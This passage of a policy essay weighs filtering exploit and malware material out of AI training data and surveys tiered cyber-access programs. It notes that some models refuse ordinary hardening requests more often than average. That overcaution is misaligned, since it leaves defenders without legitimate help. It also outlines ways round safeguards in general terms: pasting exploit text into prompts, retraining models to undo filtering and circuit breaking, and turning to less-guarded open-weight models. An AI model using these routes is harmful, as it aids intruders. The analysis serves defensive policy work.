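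The attack material was not necessarily responsible. Security writing mixes all three levels of attack knowledge with advice on defense, and any of these might have raised the scores. Adding text to a model already trained on a wide range of material is also different from removing text before training starts, because a model trained on many descriptions of password spraying probably learns less from another one than it did from the first.

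A variation on these projects could test, at modest cost, how much exploit detail contributes separately from other security text. A company could continue training one copy of a model on all its security text, and a second copy on the same text with the working exploits and malware code replaced by other security writing of equal length. Both copies would then investigate the same logs, look for weak settings on the same computers and write rules to detect the same intrusions. If the second copy did just as well, exploit detail would add little for defenders beyond what the original model had already learned. To find out whether the model needs that earlier exposure too, researchers would have to filter the original training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

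## What does each position imply for filtering AI training data?

Neither Sager nor Ranum was writing about language models, so what their positions imply for training data must be inferred. The link is fairly direct, because filtering removes knowledge from a model and the positions differ over who needs that knowledge.

### Who needs what from a general model?

If every defender must understand attacks, a general-purpose model should keep all three levels of attack knowledge: statistics, technique descriptions and exploit detail. Most defenders will never take a six-day SANS course, and for many of them a model may be the only instruction available. But some can learn from courses and practice machines, so the model needn't contain everything they have to know. In Mink's experiment, students who had heard how attacks work gained no clear practical benefit from carrying out more of them.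 Even someone who believes every defender must understand attacks might therefore accept a model that keeps the technique descriptions but loses some of the exploit code.

If only the people who rank defenses must understand attacks, developers can filter exploit detail out of a general model's training data and keep statistics and descriptions of attacks, which are mostly what CIS used to build its list. But specialists who study attacks directly now use AI models too, as Hugging Face's responders did, so this position implies that a small group should keep access to exploit detail.

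If hygiene is enough, most users lose little even when the filter also removes descriptions of attack techniques. But hardening guides often name the attacks they prevent, so a crude filter could remove the advice that hygiene depends on.

These claims all concern what defenders would lose. Even if that loss is small, the case for filtering depends on how much filtering would hinder attackers. ATT&CK is public, so leaving it out of the training data might barely slow intruders down. If so, even a developer who thinks most defenders could do without ATT&CK should include it.

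### Sorting eight kinds of document

The table applies the three positions to eight kinds of security writing. A vulnerability advisory is a public notice that names a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. A detection rule is a pattern that makes monitoring software raise an alarm. An exploit write-up explains how to use a flaw and usually includes working code. "Can go" means that most defenders would lose little if that kind of writing were filtered out.

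| Document | Every defender must understand attacks | Only those who rank defenses must | Hygiene is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening guide | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Vulnerability advisory | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Patch | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| ATT&CK entry | Keep | Keep | Can go |
| Detection rule | Keep | Keep | Can go |
| Incident report | Keep | Keep, without the intruder's code | Keep the advice; the rest can go |
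| Exploit write-up | Keep | Keep the explanation; the code can go | Can go |
| Malware source | Keep | Can go | Can go |

Supporters and critics of the doctrine should agree that a filter is bad if it removes hardening guides, advisories and patches, which most defenders use from day to day.

The ranking and hygiene columns differ mainly on ATT&CK entries, detection rules and incident reports. The underlying question is whether an ordinary organization should try to detect intruders or only keep them out. The evidence on hygiene favors keeping these documents, because lack of detection was a weakness of both Cyber Essentials and the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

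Patches are a difficult case for filtering because they also help attackers, by showing where the flaw was. But they are ordinary code, found in the history of almost every software project, and a model trained without any would program poorly. So a filter acceptable under all three positions would still leave material in the training data that helps attackers.

OpenAI draws a similar line for its models' answers, close to the one in the ranking column. When GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit for a published flaw, it offers instead to write a version scanner, rules for searching logs, detection signatures, or a document explaining the impact and the fix without the exploit.

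A document's topic has little to do with whether it should be filtered. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), who test models for Scale AI, a company that sells such testing, point out that an explanation of ransomware and a working copy share a topic, but only the working copy can lock a hospital's files. They warn that testers who score by topic will end up refusing both or allowing both. They were discussing answers, but a filter that sorts training documents by topic would have the same problem.

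Their graders measure harm by what the user would still have to supply, and a developer could judge a page of training text the same way. Password spraying is easy to turn into a script, so a filter using this test would treat a description of it more like exploit detail than it would a description of a subtle operating system flaw, a difference the table can't show.

### What filter errors cost

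Even if everyone agreed on the table, a program would have to sort the documents, and it would make mistakes. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 security documents, 2,000 contain exploit detail. A trained classifier correctly removes 90 percent of those and wrongly removes 5 percent of the other 8,000. A keyword list removes 95 percent of the exploit documents, but also 60 percent of the others.

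| Filter | Exploit documents removed | Exploit documents left | Other documents removed | Mistakes as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1,800 | 200 | 400 | 18% |
| Keyword list | 1,900 | 100 | 4,800 | 72% |

The keyword list catches 100 more exploit documents than the classifier, but it also catches 4,400 more harmless ones, or 44 for each additional exploit document. Someone who looked only at the catch rates for exploit documents would choose the list.

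The list is a bad choice for anyone who accepts the ranking claim, because it removes more than half of the statistics and descriptions that the model was supposed to keep. It is almost as bad for someone who thinks hygiene is enough. If 1,000 of the harmless documents are hardening guides and the errors fall evenly, the list removes 600 of them, while the classifier removes 50. The errors may well fall more heavily on hardening guides, since the models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused hardening requests more often than average. Someone who accepts the every-defender claim would also count the 1,800 correct removals as a loss.

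Removing 60 percent of the documents removes less than 60 percent of the knowledge, because common advice appears on many pages. If ten documents give the same advice and the list removes each one independently, all ten disappear only about 0.6 percent of the time. Famous exploits can survive for the same reason. With ten copies, at least one gets past the classifier about 65 percent of the time and past the list about 40 percent of the time, though a model may not learn much from a single copy. Both filters are therefore most likely to remove knowledge that few people have written down, such as an obscure exploit or advice on securing an unusual hospital device. These figures assume that each copy is filtered independently, but copies tend to share vocabulary, so a real keyword list would often keep or remove them all together.

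The biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues compares the two methods. In the last phase of training, their keyword list alone removed 9.36 percent of the documents. Rechecking the flagged documents with a classifier cut that figure by nearly half, to 4.96 percent. They also replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model still trained on about as much science as before. A developer who filtered out exploits could replace them with hardening guides and detection rules.

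### Can attackers replace what a filter removes?

The simplest way around a filter is to give the model the missing text. The filtered biology models could use facts from an abstract placed in the prompt, and an attacker can paste in an exploit write-up just as easily. A model with web access can search for one itself.

One reply is that the attacker still has to know what to look for, which is an obstacle for a beginner but not for an expert. Another is that developers can combine filtering with other protections. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, and found that it helped where filtering didn't. But none of their defenses held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. Defenders can supply text too, for example by pasting an ATT&CK entry into the prompt next to the log, so filtering hinders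 them less as well.

A capable model may also work out an exploit from its general knowledge of programming. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has tested this on a leading model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

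The measures doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeded on most of the test and did better than its predecessor. The difference could matter more in a long attack. If the scores were the chance of success at each of five stages, the whole attack would work 61 percent of the time without the measures and 35 percent with them. That assumes the attacker gets only one try at each stage, and attackers often get more.

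Moonshot's result is good evidence that removing cyber data doesn't remove hacking ability from a strong programmer. It is weaker evidence about what defenders lost. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Moonshot's test includes finding vulnerabilities, so the same measures probably made the model somewhat worse at these inspections.

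### Do open-weight models make filtering pointless?

Attackers can also choose a different model. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent six models 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. An AI judge flagged answers that were geared to attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave such answers to 44 percent of the requests. Every leading closed model did so for less than 16 percent, and the best two for less than 1 percent. Oathout and colleagues conclude that a closed model that won't tell a developer how a port scanner works "protects no one", because the attacker will go elsewhere.

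However, the test measured only willingness to help, and an attacker also needs a capable model. TechInformed reports that in a simulated network attack, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The later steps required more specialist knowledge. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model therefore gets more willing but less capable help, at least for a few months.

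The security writer Joshua Saxe (2026) thinks such a short delay isn't worth the harm to defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe argues that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organization, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. Defenders also outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Attackers are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose developer watches for abuse when they can retrain an open-weight one for attacks. Saxe would therefore make the full security abilities of closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse.

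Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, Saxe fears, much of the democratic world could come to depend on models that run commands on its servers and are indirectly controlled by the Chinese government. Saxe admits that stronger open-weight models would also help attackers but considers this dependence far more dangerous.

The case for closed models is fairly strong, since monitoring gives their developers a way to respond that open-weight developers lack. But a delay of a few months has some value if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the new models find. Saxe's reassurance that "the sky is not falling" is also less convincing now than it was in July, because the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, though these still exploited known weaknesses, as Saxe would have expected.

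Saxe's priorities are close to those of the hygiene camp. Saxe would first use AI to fix exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor authentication, outdated software, excessive privileges and broken logging. A model could help with nearly all of this without exploit details. A filter would do more to hinder Saxe's other aim, which is to find unknown flaws before attackers do. Saxe doesn't consider filtering, but a filtered American open-weight model could reduce the dependence on Chinese models while giving attackers less help than an unfiltered one would.

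The availability of open-weight models is a better argument against restricting closed models than against filtering open ones. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, suspend accounts and respond when someone finds a new way around its safeguards, so a filter adds relatively little. None of these measures works once people have downloaded a model. According to The Decoder, the UK institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A filter is one of the few protections that stay with the model after release.

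But the filter works only if other developers use one too. If four of the five best open-weight models lack exploit detail, an attacker will download the fifth. Developers also can't recall older models, so a filter can only limit what each new release adds. Moonshot seems to accept this, since AsiaOne quotes its aim of not releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because closed models are ahead, Moonshot can meet that standard and still give attackers who use only open-weight models a more capable model than they had before.

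### One model for everyone and another for experts

A possible compromise is to train two versions of the model. The developer trains a general model on filtered text, copies it, and continues training the copy on the text that the filter removed. Everyone can use the general model, but only vetted specialists can use the copy.

This suits the ranking claim well, and it also suits the hygiene position if the filter leaves the hardening guides in. It suits the every-defender claim badly, because the vetted group would have to include almost everyone who looks after a computer network.

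The compromise also has a technical difficulty. The filtered biology models were attractive because they resisted later training on the missing subject, but that resistance could make the expert version expensive to train, or leave it worse than a model trained on the full data from the start. A developer has more text and computing power than most attackers, so this may be manageable, but the experiment didn't test it. The expert version would be a tempting target for thieves too, and filtering wouldn't protect it.

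A company with closed models can get much of the same effect more cheaply by giving one model two sets of safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do this, and neither describes its access program as depending on a general model trained without material about attacks. The programs had the following tiers in late 2026.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals with paid plans |
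| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 people |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organizations and individuals with paid plans |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Organizations |

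Broadly, the lower tiers let people study attack material and the higher ones let them produce it.

The closest thing to a separate expert version is a model OpenAI released in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities within the limits researchers set. Organizations in the Red tier need separate approval to use it. An earlier model in the series, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95 percent of advanced security requests in OpenAI's own test, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. The difference probably reflects refusals more than knowledge, but it shows how much help specialists can miss without access.

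Two versions make more sense for an open-weight developer, which can't rely on safeguards after release. It could publish the filtered model and keep the expert one on its own servers, where it can check who uses it.

### Who is left out?

Any scheme with an expert version has to decide who counts as an expert, and existing programs show who has trouble qualifying. The largest group is probably people who don't think of themselves as security professionals, such as a school administrator who spends an hour a week on security and is unlikely to apply to a verification program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", though they allow routine tasks such as reviewing code and patching known flaws. If basic security hygiene matters most, the quality of the general version matters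 more than that of the expert version.

Individual researchers can get only the lowest tier of access at either company. OpenAI's Blue tier requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which is reasonable protection against a stolen account. But it reduces refusals only on certain older models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the UK institute's hardened network, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. Anthropic is more generous and includes its newest Mythos model in Defense Access.

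New and very small testing firms may not get Anthropic's permission to write exploits. Anthropic asks a firm for an established credential, such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show a recent report, contract or client reference. A person who tests alone can't qualify for Red Team Access. These rules keep out impostors, but they also favor established firms.

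An organization that relies on an outside security firm, such as a small hospital, depends on whether that firm has the right approval. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak users to work for customers and refers security firms that do to a separate partner program. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service and doesn't yet approve products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

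Anthropic also considers the legal environment where an applicant operates, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A legitimate defender may be unable to change its location or clients.

Both companies are trying to reach defenders who lack money. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Nonprofits and open-source maintainers can also apply for credits, although *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither funding nor model access.

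Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models. Maintainers receive the findings without needing to qualify for access to the model or know how to write an exploit. This is the same division of labor as in the CIS Controls, with an AI model doing some of the specialists' work. The scans could help many of the people whom the access programs leave out, whether or not the general models keep exploit detail. But maintainers still have to check the findings and fix the flaws, and Anthropic says they are severely short of resources.
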